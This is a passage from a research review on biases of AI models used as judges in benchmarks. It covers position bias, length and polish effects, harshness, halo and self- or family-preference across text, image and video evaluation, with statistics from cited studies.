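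The judge must not accept a stated result as proof that the procedure was carried out. Diao and colleagues distinguish between showing a process and stating its result. If a video is supposed to show marbles adding two numbers, the marbles have to produce the sum by touching the parts of the machine, and the correct number on screen is not enough. Fu and colleagues similarly tell the judge not to infer that a step happened from the final state, or that two objects touched from the frames before and after the supposed contact.

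Such instructions are sensible, but the judge may not follow them. GPT-5.6 Sol had been told never to assume that a step took place because the task called for it, and it was still far too lenient with LTX 2.3. Withholding misleading claims may be safer than telling the judge to ignore them. Diao and colleagues never give their judges the agents' notes. WebJudge's results are consistent with the idea that leaving out the final answer helps, although its procedure differs from the older ones in other ways too. Researchers can't withhold a claim that appears as a caption in the video itself.

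## Which biases do judges show besides favouring themselves?

A judge is biased if its verdict depends on something unrelated to the quality of the output, such as the order in which two videos are shown. Researchers usually test for this by changing only that factor and running the judge again. They have mostly done so with written answers and still images, so there is less evidence for video.

### The order of two outputs

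In pairwise comparisons, some judges tend to pick whichever output comes first, and others whichever comes second. Repeating the comparison with the outputs swapped reveals this bias, because a judge that picks the same position both times has chosen a different output each time.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four older open-weight families judge pairs of written answers from those same families, in both orders. The judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time, and swapping the order reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs. The reversal rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5.

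Random error alone can't explain a rate above 50%. Suppose a judge really prefers one of the answers but picks it only with probability p each time, whatever the order. The two verdicts then conflict with probability

R = 2p(1 − p).

This is largest when p is 0.5, which means the judge is tossing a coin, and even then R is only 0.5. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first place with probability q reverses with probability

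R = q² + (1 − q)²,

which is above 0.5 unless q is exactly 0.5. Gemma's rate corresponds to a q of about 0.88. A rate below 50% doesn't clear a judge, though. Those of Llama and Qwen could come from random error, a mild position bias or both.

Judges of images have the same problem. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) showed five judges 616 pairs of edited images, each pair made from the same original and instruction. For video, *PlaylistEval* (2026) swapped written answers to questions about long videos, and *AesRM* (2026) swapped the videos themselves. The scorers *AesRM* tested included UniRM, a model trained on human preferences.

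| Judge | What it compared | Verdicts changed by the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Edited images | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | Edited images | 31.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Edited images | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Edited images | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Edited images | 10.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Answers about long videos | 49.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Answers about long videos | 21.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Answers about long videos | 14.8% |
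| UniRM | Videos, two test sets | 29.9% and 10.4% |

The figures for edited images include changes to or from a tie. GPT-4o changed its verdict on about three pairs in ten, twice as many as GPT-5.5. UniRM's two results suggest that the rate of changed verdicts depends on the pairs as well as the judge.

The direction of position bias also varies. When GPT-4V compared generated images in *Multi-LoRA Composition for Image Generation* (2024), one method won 60% of comparisons when its image came second and 51% when it came first. In Yagubyan's test on chatbot answers, GPT-4o-mini instead favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

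Ogata, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *MEDit-Bench*, found that the order in which two videos were shown had a large effect on the judge's choice. The videos were edits of real footage, not generated clips. Professional editors and AI models each cut a long video down to convey a message, such as "The revenge of the white rabbit". A Gemini model then judged whether the professional's edit or Gemini 3 Pro's conveyed the message better. It chose the professional's edit 55.6% of the time when that edit came first and 20.2% when it came second.

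Running the judge again in the same order would not have exposed its position bias, because repeated runs agreed on 83% to 87% of pairs. Comparing it with human viewers might not have exposed the bias either. The viewers preferred the professional edits 56.7% of the time, so a team that always put those edits first would have seen an almost perfect match. The human figure is also uncertain, because the viewers always saw the professional edit as "Video A" and may have had a position bias of their own.

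Some researchers report only a judge's overall lean towards one position. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the absolute difference between how often a judge prefers the first position and how often it prefers the second. Opposite preferences can cancel out in this measure. A judge that always picks the first position on half the pairs and the second on the other half would get a perfect score of zero, even though the order decided every verdict and the reversal rate would be 100%.

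### What judging both orders repairs

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and average the verdicts, so that a pair counts as a tie if the verdict changes with the order. A judge that always picks whichever output is shown first then gives each system half a point per pair.

Averaging also removes any real but weak preference the judge had for one of the two outputs, along with the position effect. In Awuni and colleagues' study, this includes any preference for the judge's own family on the reversed pairs. With Gemma 2 as the judge, about 79 of every 100 pairs would become ties, and the ranking would depend on the other 21. Huang and colleagues therefore describe the rule as filtering out the instability instead of resolving it.

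Averaging over both presentation orders also does not correct a judge's other errors. In Ogata and colleagues' test, the judge's preference rate for the professional edits averaged 37.9% across the two orders, so it preferred the AI's edits overall. The human viewers preferred the professionals' edits.

Asking the judge to write out its reasoning first may not reduce the effect of answer order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested GPT-4o and other judges on pairs of written answers, showing each pair in both orders. Leaving out the reasoning always reduced the mean squared difference between the judgments in the two orders, which depends mostly on the largest swings, but it sometimes increased the average difference. Perhaps long reasoning often favours one answer early, and the rest of the text then supports that answer.

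Pointwise scoring avoids order effects because the judge sees only one output at a time.

### Length, polish and on-screen text

Earlier studies, summarised by Huang and colleagues, found that text judges favour longer answers. Extra words may make an answer look more thorough without adding anything, but they may also improve it, so a simple correlation between length and score is weak evidence of bias. The size of the effect evidently varies, because *MLLM-Bench* (2023) found that GPT-4V had almost no preference for longer answers to questions about images.

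A better test is to equalise the lengths and judge again. *FVScore* (2026) does this for written feedback on videos. Its feedback averaged 460 tokens, while that of three rival methods averaged 183 to 324. The researchers lengthened the rivals' feedback to between 381 and 431 tokens, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the methods again. This test isn't perfect either, since lengthening a text may also improve it.

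Richer colours, a sharper picture or a caption might sway a judge of video, much as extra length can sway a judge of text. Huang and colleagues tested such features on still images. They altered images without touching the requested edit and compared each judge's ratings before and after, on scales from 1 to 10. They also had to measure how much the ratings changed when nothing relevant had changed, because GPT-5.5's ratings moved by about a point between identical runs. The table gives the range of average effects across the five judges.

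| What changed | Instruction following | Editing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger colours | −0.09 to +0.10 | −0.17 to +0.02 |
| More contrast, warmth and sharpness | +0.05 to +0.12 | −0.18 to −0.02 |
| Caption stating the requested edit | 0.00 to +0.39 | −0.24 to +0.11 |
| Word from the instruction in a band at the top | −0.67 to −0.17 | −1.07 to −0.55 |
| Small unrelated sticker | −1.04 to −0.63 | −1.41 to −0.82 |
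| Prompt claims that earlier reviewers loved the edit | +0.24 to +0.45 | +0.41 to +0.62 |

Polishing the pictures made little difference to the ratings, although the filters were mild. Most additions to the picture lowered the ratings, whereas added length raises ratings of text. Some of this drop may be fair, since a sticker does spoil a picture. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they would need human ratings of both versions to be sure. The lower ratings for instruction following are harder to defend because the requested edit was still intact.

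GPT-4o had the largest gain from a caption, 0.39 points for instruction following. The caption only described the intended edit, so it was not evidence that the edit had worked. This resembles how the web-agent judges accepted an agent's claim to have finished a task.

The false claim about earlier reviewers raised every judge's ratings. In pairwise comparisons, all five judges agreed less with people when told that 90% of people had preferred the image that people had actually rejected. A benchmark should therefore keep other reviewers' opinions out of the prompt.

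These results may not carry over to generated video, but *UniVBench* (2026) includes an example of a judge focusing on surface appearance. In a clip of someone slicing a cucumber, the judge criticised the skin for lacking the wrinkles and white dots of a reference image. People noticed that the knife was cutting the cucumber in a direction that didn't match the slices on the board, but the judge missed this.

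If developers know which judge a benchmark uses, they can shape their systems' outputs to please it.

### Harsh judges, lenient judges and bunched scores

Some judges score more harshly than people, some score more leniently, and some give nearly everything the same score, as GPT-4o often did in *Video-Bench* when it scored videos one at a time. A team can check whether a judge is too harsh or lenient by comparing its average scores with people's, separately for weak and strong systems. Plotting how often the judge uses each score shows whether its scores are bunched together.

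*InteracVid* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for generated video with sound. Its systems produce a livestreamer's response to a viewer's comment. A planner describes the response in words, and a generator turns the description into a video. Gemini 3.1 Pro and ten people rated the same sample of videos from 1 to 5 for relevance, appropriateness and expressiveness. In the table, "trained" means trained on the researchers' livestream data, and a real description is one written from the streamer's actual response.

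| Planner and generator | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, neither trained | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5, neither trained | 2.25 | 1.62 |
| Qwen3.5, generator trained | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| InternVL3.5, generator trained | 3.40 | 3.17 |
| InternVL3.5, both trained | 3.69 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3.5, both trained | 3.74 | 3.76 |
| Real description, generator untrained | 3.98 | 4.29 |
| Real description, generator trained | 4.12 | 4.39 |

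The judge's scores have a 0.96 correlation with people's across the eight systems, but they were lower than people's for the two weakest systems and higher for the two strongest. This distorts the size of improvements. With the Qwen planner, training the generator raised people's scores by 1.04 points and the judge's by 1.83. With the InternVL planner, training the planner as well raised people's scores by 0.29 points but the judge's by only 0.08. On expressiveness alone, the judge's scores covered a narrower range (1.57 to 3.50) than people's (1.48 to 3.96).

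This bias doesn't always run in the same direction. GPT-5.6 Sol was far too lenient with the weakest generators of laboratory videos, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro was too harsh with the weakest systems here. A correction designed for one judge and task could therefore make another benchmark worse.

Another way to check a judge's standards is to have it score real recordings, which should do very well. *T2AV-Compass* (2025) did this with 100 real clips. They scored higher than generated video, particularly on complex interactions and motion, and the paper concluded from this that its judge doesn't over-praise generated video. But a judge can rank real clips first and still score bad generated ones too highly. The test is better at revealing harshness. The real clips got only 83.5 out of 100 for sound effects, and the paper suggests that the judge may have marked them down for ordinary background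 noise.

### How far apart judges can be

The most thorough measurement of harshness covers only text. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting data, and had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese school essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the human graders did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Although these two judges differed by 219 points on average on the same essays, all 12 judges' scores had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56.

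Trained human raters differ much less. On four sets of English essays, two human raters' average scores differed by at most about 1% of the scale, while those of the most lenient and harshest of 11 model judges differed by 15% to 33%. The extremes of 11 judges will be further apart than two raters, but by a fairer measure of spread the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the judges' order of harshness in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English.

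Such differences matter most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed with the human graders but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite. Using 100 human-graded essays to correct Nova Lite's average harshness reduced this to 10%, but it then passed another 16% that the human graders had failed. A robotics team that keeps only rollouts scoring 4 or more faces the same kind of problem.

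The judges also seemed to compress the scale, scoring the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Some of this is a statistical artefact. Essays end up in the bottom fifth partly because a human grader happened to be harsh, so almost any second grader would score them higher. To avoid this, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The compression remained in two of the four sets, was absent in one and reversed in the last.

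### Halo

Halo occurs when an overall impression influences scores that should be separate. A judge that finds a video beautiful might also give it extra points for physics. Sub-scores normally correlate because good work tends to be good in several ways, so Sunkavalli first removed the part of the sub-scores that overall quality and harshness could explain, then measured how strongly the remainders correlated.

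When judges and people scored the same essays on the same criteria, the median judge showed less halo than either of the two human raters. Its correlation was 0.19 on one set of essays, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the human raters, and 0.37 on another set, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The first comparison suggested that judges show at least as much halo as trained people, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. These judges do show halo, but there is no good evidence that it is worse than in people.

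Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 for six cheap judges. This evidence comes only from essays, but a video benchmark could have the same problem if it asks for several scores at once. Ma and colleagues use separate prompts for physics and instruction following, which is a sensible precaution, although the judge has to process every video twice.

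## Do judges favour their own outputs or those of their own family?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same bias toward outputs of models from the same developer or lineage. Both are harder to measure than position bias, because researchers can swap the order of two answers without changing them, but can't easily change who wrote an answer without changing the answer too. If GPT-4 judges a contest and also wins it, it may be biased, or it may have written the best answers.

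### Early findings

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared how often six chatbots won when different models judged and when people judged. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher with GPT-4 as the judge than with human judges, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher with Claude-v1 as the judge. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models. Because the differences were small and the data limited, the researchers drew no conclusion about bias. A controlled test would have meant rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, which they considered difficult.

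Two papers from 2024 proposed different causes of self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained models on a small number of examples to recognise their own summaries. The models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them. The researchers took this as initial evidence that models favour their own text because they recognise it.

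Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested eight models and found a particularly strong self-preference in GPT-4. They linked it to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The judges gave low-perplexity text higher scores than people did, whether or not the judges had written it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so favouring such text would look like self-preference even if the judge did not recognise the text as its own.

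### How much of the preference is earned?

A judge may be right to prefer its own answers. Wei-Lin Chen and others tested this in 2025 on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the study found that stronger models favoured themselves more, but largely because their answers were objectively better. The same paper also cites a 2026 study by Roytburg and others, which attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which answer is better.

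Open-ended questions have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore used three other models as a reference: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their DBG score (short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is

DBG = (share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer) − (share in which the reference judges pick it).

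In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B judged the same pairs of answers, one from each model. The reference judges gave Qwen 54.5% of the wins and Qwen gave itself 52.3%, so its DBG score is −2.2 points and, if anything, it underrated its own answers. Without the reference, Qwen would seem to favour itself slightly, because Llama gave it only 50.0%.

The reference is made of model judges, so Chen and colleagues compared it with human choices on 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model. The reference judges gave the large model 66% of the wins and people gave it 63%. The judges and people agreed on only 74 of the pairs, a kappa of about 0.43. The reference is therefore more trustworthy for an overall win rate than for a single pair.

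A high DBG score can also reflect poor judging rather than self-preference, which matters for small judges. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7 points when its answers competed with those of Llama-3.1-70B, whereas the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. If the reference judges gave the smallest model 8% of the wins, a judge that tossed a coin would give it 50% and get a DBG score of 42 without any self-preference. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models show less self-preference, but much of the difference between small and large models could come from how well they judge.

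The score also depends on the opponent. In Chen and colleagues' model, the chance that a judge picks its own answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(quality gap + bias))).

If two answers are equally good, a bias of 0.4 raises the chance that the judge picks its own from 50% to about 60%. If the judge's own answer is 3 units better, the same bias raises that chance only from 95.3% to 96.8%. A strong model that competes with weak ones can therefore have a low DBG score even when its bias is large enough to change the result of a close comparison.

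Chen and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, which is close to the experiment that Zheng and colleagues had thought difficult. In one style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. This suggests that judges respond partly to style, though the rewriting may also have narrowed the gap in quality between the answers, which would lower the score of any judge that often guesses.

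### Comparing judges on the same candidate

In September 2026, Awuni and colleagues published a measure of family preference that needs no reference judges. It uses the 9,312 verdicts from the four model families in their test of position bias. No judge evaluated its own answers, so any extra credit it gave to answers from its own family is family preference, not self-preference.

Let P(j, c) be the average support that judge j gives candidate family c, counting 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Awuni and colleagues split it into four parts:

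P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc.

μ is the overall mean, a_j is the judge's general generosity, b_c is the candidate's general strength, and γ_jc is the remaining effect specific to that judge and candidate. Any family preference is part of γ_jc when the judge and candidate come from the same family. The b terms sum to zero, as do the γ terms for each judge and for each candidate. The two candidates in a comparison always share exactly one point, so every judge's average score is 0.5. Therefore μ is 0.5 and every a_j is zero.

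The obvious way to measure family preference is to stay with one judge and compare its support for its own family, f, with its average support for the other three. The judge's own family gets 0.5 + b_f + γ_ff. Since the b terms and the γ terms each add up to zero, the other three families average 0.5 − (b_f + γ_ff)/3. The difference is

(4/3) × (b_f + γ_ff).

This mixes the preference with b_f, the family's strength. A judge from a strong family will look biased even if it is fair.

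The alternative is to stay with one candidate and compare its own family's judge with the other three judges. All four judges assess the same answers, so b_f appears on both sides and cancels. The own-family judge contributes γ_ff and the others average −γ_ff/3, which leaves

(4/3) × γ_ff.

The two calculations give very different results for the strongest and weakest families.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Comparison within one judge | Comparison between judges |
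|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each scored their own family 0.076 higher than the other judges did. Qwen received 0.620 from its own judge and 0.544 from the others, while Yi received 0.497 and 0.421. Comparing each judge's score for its own family with its scores for other families would suggest that only the Qwen judge was biased. It gave the other families an average of 0.460, which is 0.160 less than it gave Qwen, while the Yi judge gave the other families 0.501, about the same as it gave Yi.

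Averaged over the four families, the lift is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Both methods give the same average because the strengths of the four families cancel out, so the choice of method matters only for deciding which judge is biased. For rough comparison, Awuni and colleagues note that the median gap between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat leaderboard, was 1.09 points. The leaderboard measures something different, but a lift of this size could matter in a close ranking, and they found that the make-up of a panel changed some winners.

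The estimated lift held up in most of the study's checks. Adding human verdicts on answer quality to the analysis did not weaken it, although the two human raters agreed on only 66.5% of pairs. Removing Qwen as a judge reduced the lift to 3.7 points, so its size depends on which models take part. The study included no commercial models.

Not all judges favour their own outputs. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of supposedly equal quality. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. Eight judges favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no significant preference either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time,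 against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%.

This comparison is again within one judge, so it works only if the answers are equally good. Yang and colleagues counted two answers as equal if their average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within 0.25 points out of 10. But those two models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer. If LongCat's answers were somewhat better than their scores, LongCat would look biased for choosing them. Asking the other 19 judges about the same pairs would help settle this.

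Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, compared different judges' ratings of the same model's answers. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than the other judges did, while GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher. These are percentages of Elo ratings, which have no natural zero, so their size means little. The direction of each difference may also have a cause other than self-bias. A judge that can't distinguish good answers from bad ones pulls all ratings towards the middle, which lowers a strong model's rating and raises a weak one's. GPT-4o was one of the stronger models tested, and GLM-4-Flash was probably one of the weaker ones.

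### Predictable text and author labels

Awuni and colleagues also tested the idea that judges favour familiar text. They recorded the probability that each judge assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) in the first 400 characters of an answer. The typical probability per token was about 50% for answers from the judge's own family and about 25% for answers from other families.

They then added this predictability to a statistical model that already allowed for quality, style and length. The estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on the model's log-odds scale, but remained statistically significant. The drop fits the explanation Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 but doesn't prove it, because a judge may find an answer both predictable and good for the same reason. Awuni and colleagues suggest an experiment that varies predictability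 while keeping quality fixed.

Chae and colleagues removed differences in writing style by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten models from 2026 a list of 200 sentences describing characters, settings, events and styles, and each model repeatedly picked 20 for a story. The models then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7, without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten scored their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, averaging 4.88 for its own selections and 3.79 for the others', but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly.

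The average self-preference was 0.003 points across eight of the ten judges, after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the harshness of the judges. Including the other two, which gave almost everything the same one or two scores, raised the average to 0.18. A further analysis of all ten let the effect differ between judges. It found no significant average preference but large differences between judges, so some may favour their own selections while others mark theirs down.

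Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model had a recognisable pattern of choices. That conclusion seems too strong. Every selection consisted of sentences from the same list, so no model had written any of the text. If judges favour wording they would produce themselves, the experiment removed the feature they respond to.

Their second experiment produced a clearer result. They chose selections that a judge had scored about equally, then told it that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labelled "own" scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled "other", and their true source made no measurable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their scores without labels, Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for work labelled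 as its own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's.

The effect doesn't always favour the supposed author. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12. A benchmark can avoid most of this problem by not telling the judge who made an output, as Diao and colleagues do. However, a video can still reveal its source, for example through a developer's watermark. Chae and colleagues' labels didn't name any models, so their results don't show whether a watermark would affect a judge's scores.

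### Judges that see images

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, April 2026) is the largest test of multimodal judges. In its method, Philautia-Eval, twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, which produced 1,296,000 scores.

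The method first puts each judge's average scores on a common scale, so that harsh and lenient judges can be compared. Then, for each model's captions, it calculates how many standard deviations each judge's score lies from the average of all 12 judges. Like the corrected family measure, it compares judges on the same outputs.

All 12 judges scored their own captions above that average, both with and without the human captions.

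| Judge | With human captions | Without human captions |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

GPT-4o, which many visual benchmarks use, had one of the lowest self-preference scores in both settings. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score appears even lower with the human captions, but only because one other judge scored Qwen's captions extremely low, which stretched the scale. Without that judge, Qwen's score was 0.93. Unlike GPT-4o here, GPT-4 had a lot of self-preference in Wataoka and colleagues' test of written text.

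These numbers are in standard deviations, not points on the scoring scale, so even a tiny difference in points can be several standard deviations if the judges nearly agree about a model's captions. With 12 judges, no number can exceed about 3.3. InternVL2.5-8B is close to that maximum, which shows only that it stood apart from the other judges, not how many places a model would gain on a leaderboard.

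One example suggests that a model may overrate its own output because it repeats its mistakes when judging, rather than because it prefers its own style. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that mistook some wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the photograph. Most judges scored the caption below their usual level, but Gemini gave it a perfect 1.0, compared with its average of 0.76 for its own captions. It had probably misread the photograph in the same way when writing and when judging.

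Koyama and colleagues also found signs of family preference. Among four models built on Qwen, 9 of the 12 scores for one another's captions were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, which reuse some of its components or training data. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also favoured each other, and outsiders can't tell why because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained GPT-4o. A benchmark that avoids judges from the same developer may therefore still use a judge that favours some models over others. Koyama and colleagues reduced these preferences by combining several judges.

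The judges looked at real photographs and scored captions that they or other models had written, so the study provides no evidence about whether a judge favours generated pictures or videos.

### Videos written as code

VibeVideoBench comes closer because three of its judges also produced videos as agents. Diao and colleagues compared the visual scores that these judges gave to 1,886 videos. They subtracted each judge's overall average to remove its leniency, then measured how much higher or lower that judge rated each system than the other two judges did. The scale runs from 1 to 5, and the judges' scores for their own videos are in bold.

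| Maker of the videos | Gemini 4 Argon as judge | Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | **+0.03** | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.22 | **+0.16** | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.32 | +0.12 | **+0.20** |
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.17 | −0.23 | +0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.21 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −0.16 | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each rated their own videos about a sixth of a point higher than the other judges did. Gemini 4 Argon showed no such preference. Diao and colleagues point out that the judges also had biases of the same size for and against models unrelated to them. For instance, Argon favoured Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.21 points. Flash was lenient towards weak systems in general, which explains part of its preference for its own videos.

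Comparing the judges in pairs, using the published figures, further weakens the evidence for self-preference. After adjustment for each judge's leniency, GPT-5.6 Sol rated its own videos about 0.35 points higher than Argon did, but only 0.05 points higher than Flash did. Flash rated its own videos about 0.25 points higher than Argon did and 0.07 points higher than Sol did. Most of the apparent self-preference therefore comes from Argon's lower ratings of both systems.

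Human annotators liked Sol's videos less than the panels did, and Flash's more. The extra points Sol gave its own videos therefore moved its scores further from people's preferences, while those Flash gave its own may have moved its scores closer. This is only suggestive because people judged the whole video, including the sound.

The judges showed little sign of favouring their own family. GPT-5.6 Sol rated GPT-6 Astra's videos only 0.06 points higher than the other judges did, which could be chance. Flash rated Argon's videos about the same as the other judges did, and Argon rated Flash's harshly.

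Self-preference hardly affected the ranking. When Diao and colleagues scored each system without the panel that used the same model, only the last two systems swapped places, and they had been practically tied. Excluding every judge from a system's own developer left the order unchanged once the researchers corrected for leniency. Without that correction, Claude Opus 5.5 would have overtaken GPT-6 Astra, because only the OpenAI systems lost the high scores of a lenient panel.

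The agents wrote these videos as code, so the model chose the on-screen text, layout, colours and timing, much as it would choose the words of an essay. If the same model then judged the video, the video could contain patterns typical of the judge's own output. This is much less likely when a separate video generator produces the picture.

### What if the judge did not make the pixels?

GPT-4o can't favour its own video if another model generated it, but some relationships between a judge and a video generator might still produce a similar bias.

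A judge and a video generator may come from the same developer. The developer might train both on some of the same videos, or use its language model to write the captions used to train the generator. The generator would then learn to match that model's descriptions, and a judge from the same family might rate its videos especially highly. This is plausible, but none of the studies above tested it, for example by checking whether a Gemini judge favours videos from Google's generator Veo.

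A judge may also favour its own idea of a scene if the same model wrote the video prompt, whichever model generated the video. Suppose a user asks for a video of a robot putting a bottle on a pad, and a language model expands this into a detailed prompt in which the bottle stands upright with its label facing the camera. If the same language model later judges the video, it may reward the label's position, which the user never asked for. A competing generator that received only the original request would then lose points.

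In H2R-Bench, Qwen3.7-Plus drafted the rubrics, which people then corrected, and was also one of the three judges. If the model overlooks something important both when drafting and when judging, nobody may notice. This affects all the generators and doesn't automatically favour any of them, but it becomes a preference when one system has received help from the same model, such as a prompt that happens to mention everything on the checklist. Asking narrow questions may not prevent favouritism. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pombal and others that found same-family preference in rubric-based scoring of language models' outputs.

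Researchers could test for developer preference in video with the same logic that corrected the figures for Qwen and Yi. They would need judges and generators from at least two companies, with every judge scoring every generator's videos. For pointwise scores, the judges' leniency has to cancel as well, so the calculation for companies A and B is

(A's judge on A's videos − A's judge on B's videos) − (B's judge on A's videos − B's judge on B's videos).

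Suppose A's judge gives A's videos an average of 4.0 and B's videos 3.6, while B's judge gives them 3.7 and 3.5. Both judges score A's videos higher, so A's generator is probably better. But the gap is 0.4 points with A's judge and only 0.2 with B's. That difference could come from A's judge favouring A, B's judge favouring B, or one judge spreading its scores more widely than the other. Human ratings of the same videos, or scores from judges whose companies make neither generator, would help to distinguish these explanations.

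## What goes wrong when one closed model is the only scorer?

When a leaderboard has only one judge, each system's score depends partly on that judge. Diao and colleagues published enough detail to show what VibeVideoBench's results would have been if any one of its three panels had been the only judge. The table gives strict success, the share of the 239 tasks on which a system delivered a playable video that failed no core check.

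| System | Argon panel | Flash panel | Sol panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.7% | 92.5% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 73.6% | 84.5% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.8% | 71.1% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54.4% | 80.3% | 38.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 43.1% | 66.1% | 29.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.7% | 49.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 60.7% | 27.6% |
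| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.2% | 46.0% | 16.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 meets every core requirement on more than 90% of tasks when scored by one panel, but on only about half when scored by another. A company deciding whether to publish the agent's videos without checking them would draw opposite conclusions from those two figures. Kimi K3 scores higher with the Flash panel than Opus does with the Sol panel, so scores from different judges can't be compared.

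Even with the same judge, the strict success rate depends on how undecided checks are counted. The Sol panel left 6.3% of checks undecided, and strict success ignores these. If an undecided core check counted as a failure, Opus's rate would fall to 35.1% with the Sol panel but only to 90.4% with the Flash panel.

The ranking of the systems is much steadier. Only two neighbouring pairs swap places between panels: Gemini 4 Argon with DeepSeek, and GLM with GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of panel therefore has little effect on which agent is judged best, but it does affect whether any of them is judged good enough.

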